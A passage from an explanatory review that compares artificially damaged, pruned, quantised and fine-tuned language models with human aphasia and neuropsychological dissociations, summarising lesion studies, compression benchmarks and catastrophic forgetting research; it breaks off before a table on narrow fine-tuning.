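The battery adapts a short clinical test for systems that can only read and write. It has four subtests with five items each:

| Subtest | Example |
|---|---|
| Connected text | "Tell me about the best trip you ever took." |
| Word comprehension | "Which one is an animal with a mane?" (six choices) |
| Sentence comprehension | "Do you cut the grass with an axe?" |
| Repetition | "Please repeat exactly: catastrophe." |

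A scorer marks each symptom as present or absent. The symptoms include trouble finding words, invented words ("I need to buy a blorf from the store"), missing function words ("I going store") and inappropriate repetition. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* lists 19 symptoms. The lesion study scored 21, including "halting and effortful" speech, which the battery leaves out because it doesn't apply to text.

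The scorer is itself a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. To check it, speech-language pathologists scored 561 texts, 306 from AphasiaBank and 255 from damaged models. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often two scorers agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each find a symptom in 10% of texts. They would agree on 82% of texts by chance, so if they actually agree on 87%, kappa is only 0.28. The experts' kappa with one another was 0.286, averaged over symptoms with common ones counting more. Gemini's kappa with the experts' consensus was 0.255. So Gemini is nearly as reliable as a person, but mainly because people often disagree about these symptoms.

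### Attention and feed-forward lesions

Roll and colleagues damaged five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion affected one weight matrix in one layer, and the lesions covered every layer at four severities. Of the four matrices in attention, "query" and "key" determine which earlier tokens to take information from, and "value" and "output" determine what information moves. The feed-forward component in these models has three matrices. "Gate" and "up" expand a token's vector, and "down" shrinks it again.

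Each damaged model answered 20 prompts, and Gemini scored 112,426 answers. Many of these repeated the same combination of lesion and prompt, and removing the repeats leaves about 55,000.

For one prompt, a Gemma model had to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl. With the key matrix of layer 12 zeroed, it wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. With the gate matrix of its first layer zeroed, it wrote only "the. the. the." After damage to the up matrix in layer 8, it wrote, "She has a thing. The boy has a thing."

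To compare the two kinds of component, the researchers took the percentage of answers with each symptom after feed-forward lesions (*f*) and after attention lesions (*a*), and combined the differences over all 21 symptoms:

*d* = √(Σ (*f* − *a*)²)

The value of *d* was 3.73 percentage points, which is small and about the same as the effect of making a lesion one step more severe (3.68 points). The largest difference was in unclear meaning, which was 2.7 points more common after feed-forward lesions. *d* rose to 8.05 points for lesions that zeroed a whole matrix.

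The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 35 ways to divide seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the division into feed-forward and attention matrices gave the largest *d*. The difference was in broadly the same direction in all three families, though three are too few to establish a general rule. But it is much too small to diagnose a single lesion. A classifier trained on four models' symptoms to distinguish attention lesions from feed-forward lesions was right 55% of the time on the fifth model, where guessing would give 50%.

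It is also not a double dissociation. The eight symptoms that differed most were all more common after feed-forward lesions, and the published figures rule out any symptom that was more common after attention lesions by one point or more. Feed-forward lesions may simply do more harm. In the Gemma model, the feed-forward gate matrix has 27 times as many weights as the attention key matrix, so zeroing half of each removes far more weights from the gate matrix.

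Matching lesions by how much they change the model's next-token predictions should deal with this problem. Matched pairs in Gemma still differed by about 16 points. Noise could explain some of the gap between that and 3.73, because each lesion had only 20 answers, so a symptom in a single answer counts for 5 points. In a separate check with ten symptoms, random lesions of the same matrix differed from each other by 13.5 points, compared with 17.3 for lesions of different components, so most of the distance between any two lesions is noise.

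The symptoms attributed to a lesion also depend on the scorer. When Roll and colleagues had a second model, Gemma 4, rescore some of the answers, the difference between key and feed-forward lesions was about as large as with Gemini (9.9 points, against 9.2 for the same answers), but the two scorers largely disagreed about which symptoms accounted for it. A third scorer, from the Qwen family, agreed with Gemini barely more than chance would predict. Attention and feed-forward lesions also differed in simple features that need no scorer, such as the variety of words. This is modest support for claim (a), but it doesn't show which abilities a lesion impairs or spares.

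### Early and late layers

The symptoms depended more clearly on which layer was damaged. Missing function words, missing word endings and short, simplified sentences were most common after damage to the very first layers. Several symptoms of lost meaning, including invented words, peaked somewhere in the first half of the model. False starts, repeated revisions and errors that look like slips of sound peaked about 60% of the way through. Lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect.

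Roll and colleagues speculate that models do the essential work on grammar and meaning early, so that the later layers can turn the result into text. Symptoms of the same type tended to peak at similar depths. The average correlation between their depth profiles was 0.52, compared with 0.23 for symptoms of different types.

Differences in severity alone might explain why early lesions cause more grammatical symptoms and middle lesions cause more disfluency. Shallice argued that a crossover like this rules out a single shared resource, but his argument assumes that losing more of the resource never improves a score. Symptom counts don't meet that assumption, because a model that writes only "the. the. the." can't make a false start. Disfluency could therefore increase with mild damage and disappear with severe damage. Early lesions did the most harm, so they may have caused less disfluency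 than middle lesions for this reason.

The peaks are also based on few cases. Roll and colleagues rescaled each symptom to its own highest and lowest rate, which hides how rare some symptoms were. The grammatical symptoms appeared in an average of 1.1% of damaged models' answers, and the sound-like errors in 0.2%. Results for depth also differ across studies. Yang and colleagues found that invented words came mainly from damage to the last third of a larger model.

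A test on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights gives better evidence that depth and component both matter, because it measured accuracy instead of counting symptoms. Zeroing 75% of the gate matrix in layer 7 lowered accuracy by 52.5 points on questions about grammar and by 30 points on questions about meaning. The same damage to the key or up matrix had little effect. But the test had only 70 questions, and the gate lesion harmed both abilities.

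### How often each symptom appears

For comparison, Gemini scored 6,000 samples of speech from AphasiaBank, 1,000 from each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy people. Some symptoms were far more common in one group than in the other:

| Symptom | AphasiaBank speakers | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Off-topic speech | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
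| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The gap in word-finding is the most striking, since almost everyone with aphasia has some trouble finding words. It may arise because the battery's example of the symptom is "I can't find the word for that". Even a badly damaged language model always writes some token, so a failure to find the right word would usually show up as a wrong or vague word instead.

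The high rate of repetition has little to do with damage. When Roll and colleagues compared patients' and healthy people's stories with the models' longer answers, they included intact models. The table gives the average rate of the symptoms in each group:

| Type of symptom | AphasiaBank speakers | Intact models | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
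| Fluency | 15.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Speech sounds | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Repetition, stock phrases, off-topic | 14.2% | 32.3% | 33.4% |

On average, the lesions changed little. Many were mild or in late layers, where damage has little effect, and the averages combine them with the few that reduced a model's output to "the. the. the." So the comparison is mostly between people with aphasia and small models that write about as well as they did before. It doesn't show how a model would behave with damage as severe as a typical patient's.

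The models repeated themselves largely because of the decoding method. Roll and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and easily leads a small model into a loop. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* found that untuned models loop under greedy decoding even when undamaged, and penalised repetition to prevent it.

Roll and colleagues also tested one model with 25 combinations of randomness and repetition penalty. With enough of both, the loops after gate lesions disappeared. But gate lesions still caused more off-topic answers than key lesions in 24 of the 25 settings, so this difference doesn't depend on greedy decoding.

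### Which symptoms occur together

To measure whether two symptoms go together, Roll and colleagues used the phi coefficient:

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Here *a* is the number of texts with both symptoms, *b* is the number with only the first, *c* is the number with only the second, and *d* is the number with neither. φ is about 0 if the symptoms are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together.

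In the 561 texts that experts scored, 33 pairs of symptoms correlated with a φ above 0.2 among the human samples, but only three pairs did among the models' texts. A rule for recognising the classical syndromes from their symptoms matched 50 of the 306 human samples and none of the 255 from models, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

These figures are the best evidence in the study against claim (c) because they don't depend on Gemini. They also show that the syndromes fit people loosely, since five out of six human samples didn't match one either. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, which introduced the test, doesn't assign syndromes because such labels may mean little for systems without a brain's anatomy.

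A text needs several symptoms before it can fit a syndrome, and in the main experiment damaged models showed most symptoms far less often than patients did, except for repetition and drifting off topic. Some symptoms also occur together almost by definition. The battery's example of short, simplified speech is "I go store. I buy carrot", which also lacks function words and word endings. Patients who speak like this will add several pairs of symptoms to the human total, while models that rarely do will add few or none. A fairer comparison would use human and model texts with the same number of symptoms.

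In the larger collection that Gemini scored, the two patterns were somewhat alike. The φ values for pairs of symptoms in people correlated with those in models at 0.37, or 0.66 when answers containing loops were excluded. But when the researchers sampled one model's tokens randomly from the likely ones and penalised repetition, the correlation fell to 0.04. Because the pattern depends so heavily on how tokens are chosen, it is poor evidence of a syndrome.

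Roll and colleagues also compared particular lesions with types of aphasia. Broca's aphasia most resembled gate lesions and Wernicke's most resembled up lesions, but neither match was statistically reliable. The only reliable match was between anomic aphasia (trouble finding words) and lesions of the key matrix. Healthy speakers also resembled key lesions more than any other kind, so this match may only mean that both the patients' symptoms and the models' were mild.

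In another test, which didn't rely on symptoms, the researchers measured the probability a Gemma model assigned to transcripts from 50 people with aphasia and 50 healthy people. The intact model assigned lower probabilities to the patients' speech, as expected. If a lesion made the model's language more like a patient's, this gap should have narrowed. Zeroing the key or the gate matrix in layer 10 left the gap almost the same size relative to the variation between transcripts.

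### Could strokes explain the difference?

Roll and colleagues conclude that the aphasia syndromes depend heavily on the details of how people learn and process language, and would not appear in every damaged language system. On this view, earlier studies that matched models to patients found real but limited resemblances because they were searching for them.

The difference between patients and models might come from the shape of the damage rather than the organisation of the system. Patients' symptoms may cluster mainly because of the layout of the arteries, as O'Sullivan and colleagues argue, while each of Roll's lesions damaged one matrix in one layer. This explanation is an inference that nobody has tested on these data.

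Suppose that damage to area A causes one symptom and damage to area B causes another, and that the two areas have nothing to do with each other. Because one artery feeds both, 30 strokes out of 100 destroy both areas, 10 destroy only A, 10 destroy only B, and 50 destroy neither. Then:

φ = (30 × 50 − 10 × 10) / √(40 × 60 × 40 × 60) = 0.58

Now suppose that someone could make 100 lesions in the same kind of brain, but only in one area at a time. Forty destroy A, 40 destroy B and 20 are elsewhere:

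φ = (0 × 20 − 40 × 40) / √(40 × 60 × 40 × 60) = −0.67

The brain's organisation is identical in both cases, but the association between the symptoms changes from strongly positive to strongly negative. Researchers comparing the two sets of lesions might wrongly conclude that they had studied two differently organised systems.

Arteries are unlikely to explain all of the clustering in patients, since their branches didn't neatly match the dimensions Zhao and colleagues found in patients' scores. Differences in severity also make symptoms occur together, because people with severe aphasia tend to have more symptoms than people with mild aphasia. This would produce positive φ values even if each symptom had a separate cause.

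*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tested wider lesions that disabled many attention heads at once, as many as 101 in one Llama model. On the battery's longer questions, a language model judge found a median of 2.7 symptoms per answer, compared with none before the damage. Wider lesions can produce several symptoms together, as the explanation based on strokes would predict. But the judge was poor at recognising gibberish, and the Broca and Wernicke types hardly ever carried over to new prompts.

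These aphasia-like answers were also easily disrupted. For most heads in a typical lesion, switching that one head back on while the model read its prompt ended the resemblance to aphasia. The changed answers were usually gibberish, and only 13% were like healthy speech. By contrast, one would expect a patient whose stroke had spared a little more tissue to have somewhat milder aphasia. The lesions seem to have switched off unusual combinations of heads that happened to make a model sound aphasic, rather than a group whose loss reliably causes a set of symptoms.

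The search could also pick heads from anywhere in the model, whereas an artery supplies a fixed set of neighbouring areas. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to disable the same groups of components to varying extents in many copies of the model and see whether the symptoms began to cluster.

### Larger models

Models with a billion weights are small by current standards, and larger ones tolerate more damage. When Roll and colleagues zeroed weights in a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights, they detected no symptoms. A 20-question test of grammar and meaning also showed no loss of accuracy.

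The residual stream is probably part of the reason, along with the kind of self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found in a model of the same size. We may learn little about a large model from the depth at which a symptom peaks in a small one, since no single layer seems indispensable in the large model.

Damaging several layers of Qwen2.5-7B at once restored the difference between components. Zeroing a quarter of the weights in the gate matrices sent 41% of answers into repetition loops, compared with 2% when a quarter of the key-matrix weights were zeroed. Damage to the key matrices had little effect until 75% of their weights were zeroed. Once the damage was wide enough to affect the answers, the main symptom was again one that small models show without any damage.

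## Do pruning and quantisation take away some abilities before others?

Roll and colleagues saw no symptoms in a 7-billion-weight model until they damaged several of its layers at once. Developers routinely change far more of a model than that when they prune or quantise it to make it cheaper to run. The result is a widely damaged model, and researchers have tested many such models to find out which abilities suffer.

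Compression is more like diffuse brain damage than a stroke. Alzheimer's disease eventually kills cells over much of the brain, and a severe head injury can tear nerve fibres in many places at once. Quantisation is the closest match because it slightly alters almost every weight. Pruning is a looser match because it is meant to remove the parts a model needs least, and no disease selects tissue that way. Removing a block of layers is more like a focal lesion, although developers again choose layers that seem dispensable.

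Diffuse diseases can cause selective deficits. Alzheimer's disease usually impairs memory for recent events first, partly because it starts close to the hippocampus, in the region that H.M. lost. If compression impairs one ability before another, it may likewise have done more damage to the parts that the first ability needs. Alternatively, the first ability may tolerate less damage, as in Shallice's resource artefact. In that case, every kind of compression should impair it first.

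### Removing weights that seem unimportant

The simplest pruning programs delete the weights closest to zero. Newer ones also take account of the signals that each weight receives. A program called Wanda runs a sample of text through the model and gives each weight a score:

score = |*w*| × ‖*x*‖

Here ‖*x*‖ is the overall size of the input that the weight multiplies. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores. SparseGPT, a similar program, also adjusts the surviving weights to keep each layer's output close to the original. Sparsity is the share of weights deleted.

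Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, used both programs on six models with up to 33 billion weights to compare the models' use of facts stored in the weights with their use of information supplied in the prompt. Some questions came with no help, some with a passage containing the answer, and some with a passage containing a made-up answer that the model had to give. In another task, the model had to learn a rule for sorting numerical examples. The table shows how far they could prune before average accuracy in four of the models fell by more than 5%.

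| Task | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Trivia with no passage (two sets of questions) | 30% and 40% |
| Questions with a helpful passage (two sets) | 50% and 60% |
| Questions with a made-up answer in the passage | 70% |
| Learning a rule from examples | 60% |

This is a single dissociation. Copying an answer from a passage is probably easier than remembering it, so difficulty could explain part of the pattern. It is less obvious that learning a rule from examples is easier than recalling trivia.

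In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) also found that factual recall declined early when they pruned "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. As sparsity rose from 30% to 40%, a Llama model with 70 billion weights fell from 21.4 to 13.8 points out of 100 on questions that required it to recall and combine several facts. Its score on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, fell only from 63.3% to 56.7% over that range, but dropped to 26.7% at 50% sparsity. Scores on two easier reasoning tests held up until about 60% sparsity.

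A Qwen model with 32 billion weights did not follow the same order. After losing half its weights, it scored 9.3 points on the factual questions, almost the same as before, while its AIME score fell from 66.7% to 30.0%. Its factual score may have been too low before pruning for a loss to show.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, reported the opposite order from Jin and colleagues with the same two programs. After Wanda deleted half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the model kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests and only 40% on reasoning tests. The tests probably account for much of this disagreement. Jin and colleagues' models had to produce each fact, whereas von Rad and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for knowledge and mostly written solutions for reasoning.

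Guessing also makes multiple-choice scores look more robust than they are. On MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects with four options per question, the pruned model fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. It seems to have kept two-thirds of its ability, but guessing alone would score 25%:

(40.6 − 25) / (61.4 − 25) = 0.43

The model kept 43% of its advantage over guessing. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with written solutions, it kept 25% of its score. But the same correction for guessing gives about 70% on a set of science questions, so guessing doesn't explain the whole gap between knowledge and reasoning.

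Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of answer format in *The Benchmark Illusion*. They chose questions that an 8-billion-weight Qwen model answered correctly both in its own words and by choosing from four options, then deleted half its weights. For 12% of the English questions and 39% of the Swahili ones, the pruned model could no longer write the answer but still picked it from the options. Some people with aphasia can likewise recognise a name that they can't produce.

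For the answers lost to pruning, the right first token typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. When Wen and colleagues looked only at the most probable answer, pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. When they sampled ten answers to each question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Their scoring was also strict. It marked the pruned model wrong for dating the discovery of the Azores to "the 15th century", where the intact model had answered "around 1427". Some of the recall loss in Jin's models may therefore have been trouble producing an exact answer.

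Which abilities survive pruning also depends on the text that the program uses to score the weights. SparseGPT normally uses web pages. When von Rad and colleagues gave it maths and science problems instead, the pruned Llama model's GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55%, and it kept its knowledge scores. A weight that seems unimportant for web pages may matter a great deal for arithmetic, so the developers' choice of text partly determines which abilities fail first.

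### Removing whole layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a block that adds little should be dispensable. To find such blocks, they measured the angle between the vector *x* that enters a block and the vector *y* that leaves it:

*d* = (1/π) arccos(*x*·*y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖))

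They removed the block with the smallest *d*, which was usually in the later part of the model. They then briefly trained the model on ordinary text so that the remaining layers would work together.

A Llama model with 70 billion weights kept nearly its full score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) until it had lost about 40% of its layers, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. Some Qwen models collapsed after losing only 20%. Word prediction, by contrast, worsened steadily from the start. Fridriksson and colleagues argue that either the removed layers contributed nothing to language understanding or MMLU doesn't measure it. The steady decline in word prediction suggests that the test is at least part of the problem.

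Scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. The researchers suggested that later layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. But uniform damage can look like a selective loss of reasoning when a test requires long answers, because errors accumulate over many steps. For example, if compression lowers a model's chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%, its accuracy on one-step questions falls by only four points, but its accuracy on twenty-step problems falls from 82% (0.99²⁰) to 36% (0.95²⁰).

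Gromov and colleagues had some evidence against this explanation. HellaSwag doesn't require a written answer, and MMLU scores stayed fairly flat even when the model wrote out its reasoning first. But the intact model scored only about 43% with written reasoning, compared with 69% when it answered directly. The reasoning wasn't helping, so errors in it may not have mattered much.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They gave models 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B could greatly reduce accuracy, even though the model wrote no intermediate steps where it could make mistakes. Removing certain layers from a Qwen model made it lose track of brackets in code. The ability to summarise news articles mostly survived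 the loss of a layer.

Removing layers also affected fluent writing and mathematics separately in these experiments. Qwen and Llama still wrote normally after losing some of the layers that mattered most for maths. When Mistral lost layer 24, it rambled after giving a valid answer, but its task scores didn't drop. Both patterns in one model would be a double dissociation, but these came from different models with different layers.

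The contrast between types of task remained after more training. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from the Llama model and retrained it on the intact model's answers. It regained about 90% of its original scores on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required it to write text or code.

### Rounding to 8, 4 or fewer bits

Developers usually store each weight with 16 bits. To quantise a group of weights to *b* bits, they divide the range between the smallest and largest weight into equal steps and round each weight to the nearest one. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give the size of the step:

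*s* = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

If the weights in a group lie between −0.3 and 0.3, the step between allowed values is 0.0024 with 8 bits, 0.04 with 4 bits and 0.086 with 3 bits. The rounding error is at most half a step, so removing one bit roughly doubles the maximum error. Practical programs reduce the harm by protecting the most influential weights, since the whole model can depend on a few of them.

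Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Rounding to 8 bits reduced accuracy by almost nothing, and rounding the weights to 4 bits usually reduced it by about one percentage point, but rounding to 3 bits often caused serious losses. Accuracy fell up to four times as much on the hardest maths problems as on the easiest, which is an effect of difficulty within a single subject. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) similarly found losses of more than 6 to 10 points on the hardest level of a maths benchmark, even in larger models.

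Quantisation also tends to harm some languages more than others. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), 4-bit rounding reduced English scores by at most 5.4%, but it caused severe losses in several languages with little training text. One compressed Qwen model scored 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba on a test where guessing would score 10%. A model that only lacked knowledge should score close to chance, so this one was probably failing to give usable answers.

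*Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) found that 3-bit rounding reduced performance more in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic and Korean, than in French or Spanish. But the researchers tuned the rounding on English text, which may have protected performance in English and languages similar to it. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, found no consistent disadvantage for non-Latin scripts. One 4-bit method harmed them slightly more, while another did more harm to languages in the Latin alphabet. A useful test would be to tune the rounding on Arabic and see whether performance in English then drops more.

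### Finding the answer and failing to stop

Compressed reasoning models sometimes reach the right answer and then abandon it. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model to 3 bits each. Its errors on 500 maths problems rose from 72 to 265, and its average chain of thought grew from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400. The model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it in 139 of those errors, compared with 19 before rounding.

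Lotfi and colleagues gave the intact and damaged versions of the model the same text and compared their predictions for the next token. The predictions differed most at words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols. They also differed most where the intact model was uncertain, since a small error can change a choice between tokens with similar probabilities but rarely changes one made with 99% probability. Damage spread throughout a model could therefore look selective. When the researchers lowered the probability of 50 words that express hesitation, the model abandoned up to 58% fewer answers.

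The rounded model had lost some mathematical ability too. If we leave out the abandoned answers, its errors still rose from 53 to 126.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, found a similar failure after pruning. They tested a 7-billion-weight model on problems that it had solved before they pruned it:

| Outcome | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.7% | 77.8% |
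| Finished with a wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Never finished | 3.8% | 16.8% |

At 60% sparsity, 41% of the unfinished attempts already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. Giving the model four times as many tokens on AIME problems at that sparsity recovered almost no correct answers, because it mostly repeated itself.

Nguyen and colleagues then gave the pruned model the intact model's reasoning on the same maths benchmark. At the point where the intact model had stopped, the pruned model gave the "stop" marker a probability of over 90%. It could recognise when to stop but had trouble reaching that point in its own reasoning. At 70% sparsity the probability was 4%, so heavier pruning impaired recognition too.

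Neuropsychologists try to distinguish perseveration, the inappropriate repetition of a response, from a loss of the ability being tested. A compressed model's lower maths score may likewise partly reflect a failure to stop rather than a loss of mathematical ability. But we can't attribute the whole drop to a failure to stop, because most of the unfinished attempts did not contain the right answer, and the problems that the model did finish may have been the easier ones.

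### Weights that matter for only a few texts

The Goodfire researchers Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, chose what to remove in a different way. They looked at directions, each a particular combination of changes to many weights. If someone shifts a trained model's weights by a small distance *ε* in one direction, its prediction error typically rises by about:

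½*cε*²

Here *c* is the curvature in that direction. A memorised passage may be very sensitive to certain directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is low when averaged over a large sample of text. Directions that matter for many texts have high average curvature. Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature directions from the feed-forward components in three layers of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model.

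| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The contrast between recalling facts from memory and answering questions from a source text agrees with Jin and colleagues' results. The new finding is that arithmetic suffered along with factual recall while logic did not, so "reasoning" may be too broad a label for what compression harms. In one problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the intact model's reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

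Difficulty doesn't easily explain this result. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the model's maths score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Both subjects used the same format, and the intact model scored similarly on them.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that precise calculation may depend on directions with few other uses. The model also lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Its accuracy fell by 78% at naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed at naming a country's largest city. Frequent items also withstood damage better in Bullinaria's small networks. Merullo and colleagues' results are only half of a double dissociation, because nobody has removed other directions and impaired logic while sparing arithmetic and facts.

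### Does any method reverse the order?

Zhang and colleagues compressed a reasoning model with 8 billion weights in several ways, including with AWQ and GPTQ, two programs for rounding weights. They tested it on AIME and on scheduling puzzles, which ask when a person could have fitted an errand into a day. Their tables contain a reversal, although they don't discuss it as one.

| Version of the model | AIME | Scheduling |
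|---|---|---|
| Intact | 42.2% | 81.5% |
| Half the weights pruned | 6.7% | 79.6% |
| Rounded to 4 bits with GPTQ | 42.2% | 65.9% |
| Rounded to 4 bits with AWQ | 47.8% | 84.0% |

The pruned copy lost most of its ability at competition maths (AIME) and almost none at scheduling. The copy quantised with GPTQ lost nothing at competition maths and about a fifth of its scheduling score, a much milder deficit than the pruned copy's in maths. This is still a double dissociation, and it passes Shallice's stricter test. The scores are averages of three runs, but AIME has only 30 problems.

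Which ability suffers most may depend more on where the errors are than on whether pruning or quantisation caused them. AWQ also rounded the weights to 4 bits, and the scheduling score went up, so we can't conclude that pruning mainly harms mathematics and quantisation mainly harms scheduling. When Zhang and colleagues rounded just one feed-forward matrix in the first layer to 3 bits, the model scored 6.7% on AIME and 80.4% on scheduling, much like the pruned copy. Rounding the corresponding matrix in the second-to-last layer gave 33.3% on AIME and 64.4% on scheduling.

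These results support claim (a), that damage to a model can impair one ability and spare another. They give little support to claim (b), because neither test corresponds to a recognised human faculty. AIME problems need much longer answers, so the pruned copy may have failed them because it never finished answering. The scheduling deficit didn't appear when Zhang and colleagues used GPTQ on a larger Llama model, which still scored 99.9%.

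Damage that impaired use of the prompt but spared stored facts, the reverse of the order Jin and colleagues found, would be more informative. Mekala and colleagues found something close to this. They hid short pieces of information in texts of up to 128,000 tokens and asked models to find them. At that length, 4-bit rounding lowered accuracy by up to 23% on average, while the factual accuracy of biographies the models wrote from memory fell by only one or two points.

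But Jin's passages were far shorter, and Mekala and colleagues found smaller losses on shorter texts. The averages also hide large differences between models. With one rounding method, a 70-billion-weight Llama model lost up to 59% of its accuracy at finding information, whereas a Qwen model of similar size lost almost none. The same method raised the share of the Llama model's biographies with no checkable facts from 29% to 52%. So the model that lost the most ability to use its prompt also had trouble with facts. To settle the matter, researchers would need to prune and round copies of one model, then give every copy the same questions with and without a passage.

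Von Rad and colleagues found a more direct reversal between knowledge and maths. They tested two models that Nvidia had made from Llama-3.1-8B, one by removing half the layers and the other by making every layer narrower. Both had been retrained in the same way. The model with fewer layers scored slightly higher on the knowledge test MMLU (60.9% against 58.0%) and much lower on the maths test GSM8K (30.0% against 51.6%). But the narrower model did better on two other knowledge tests, so the model with fewer layers didn't retain knowledge better in general.

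Retraining complicates such comparisons, because neuropsychologists assume that damage can't add new components, and retraining might. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) describes pruned models that developers had mostly retrained on GSM8K. The models did reasonably well on that test but often wrote nonsense in reply to simple science and common-sense questions. Von Rad and colleagues saw roughly the opposite in pruned models without retraining.

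### What targeted lesions can miss

Researchers who choose a lesion for its effect on a task may have to try thousands before they find a striking deficit. The tests used later do not affect how Wanda and GPTQ alter a model, unless the developer includes similar problems in the sample text. If an ability fails early under several such programs, that result did not come from searching for a lesion that impairs it.

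Compression can also reveal abilities that more than one part of the model can support. If any of three components can support an ability, deleting one may have no visible effect, especially since later layers can partly compensate for damage to earlier ones. Pruning or quantising the whole model weakens all three at once, so researchers can increase the damage gradually and see how much spare capacity each ability has.

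Jin and colleagues also compared pruned models with smaller, undamaged ones. The smaller models were much worse than larger ones at recalling facts but nearly as good at using information in the prompt, the same pattern that pruning produced. Recall of facts therefore seems to depend on how many weights a model has in total. A lesion in one place could remove particular facts, but there may be no small set of components whose loss would remove factual memory as a whole.

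## Does fine-tuning remove one ability and spare the rest, and can lost abilities return?

Unlike pruning and quantisation, fine-tuning doesn't remove weights or make them less precise. It is an odd kind of damage because it usually improves the model at whatever the new training covers, though other abilities can get worse. A low score after fine-tuning is hard to interpret because the new training may have overwritten the old ability or given the model habits that stop the ability from showing.

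### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network 17 sums that involved adding one to a single digit. Once it knew them all, they trained it on 17 sums that involved adding two. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. It even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. French (1999) points out in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that people gradually forget old material that they never repeat. McCloskey and Cohen also gave a network a version of an experiment in which people learned a list of pairs, then a second list that gave the same items new partners. After the amount of practice on the second list at which people still retained about half of the first, the network retained almost none of it.

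The network forgets because old and new items share weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, and training on a new item finds an error *δ* in the output. The correction to the weights also changes the output for an old item, by:

−*η* (*k*ₙₑw · *k*ₒₗd) *δ*

Each *k* is the list of numbers that represents an item, and *η* sets the size of the training step. The dot means multiplying two of these lists position by position and adding the results. If 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 both activate the unit for "3", this product is positive, so correcting the answer to 2 + 3 also shifts the answer to 1 + 3. Han and colleagues proposed the same kind of interference as a cause of specialisation. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed their two lists of pairs, the network learned both.

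Transformers forget in the same way. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with two million weights on four tasks in turn, including adding three-digit numbers and sorting their digits. Training on each new task destroyed its accuracy on the earlier ones. In another run, they had the model write examples of the earlier tasks before each new one and mixed these into the training, and it lost no accuracy on the earlier tasks.

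Some forgetting seems unavoidable when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained one small model on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, then taught both Spanish while penalising changes in their predictions on text each model had generated earlier. The model trained on less text improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the other could improve at Spanish only by losing some of its English.

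### What narrow fine-tuning costs

Companies often fine-tune a finished chatbot for one profession. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models of 4 to 80 billion weights on 60,000 example answers, half of them about law. In a separate run, half were about medicine instead. They then compared each fine-tuned model with its original on 28 benchmarks. The table shows the relative changes after legal training, averaged within each model family.

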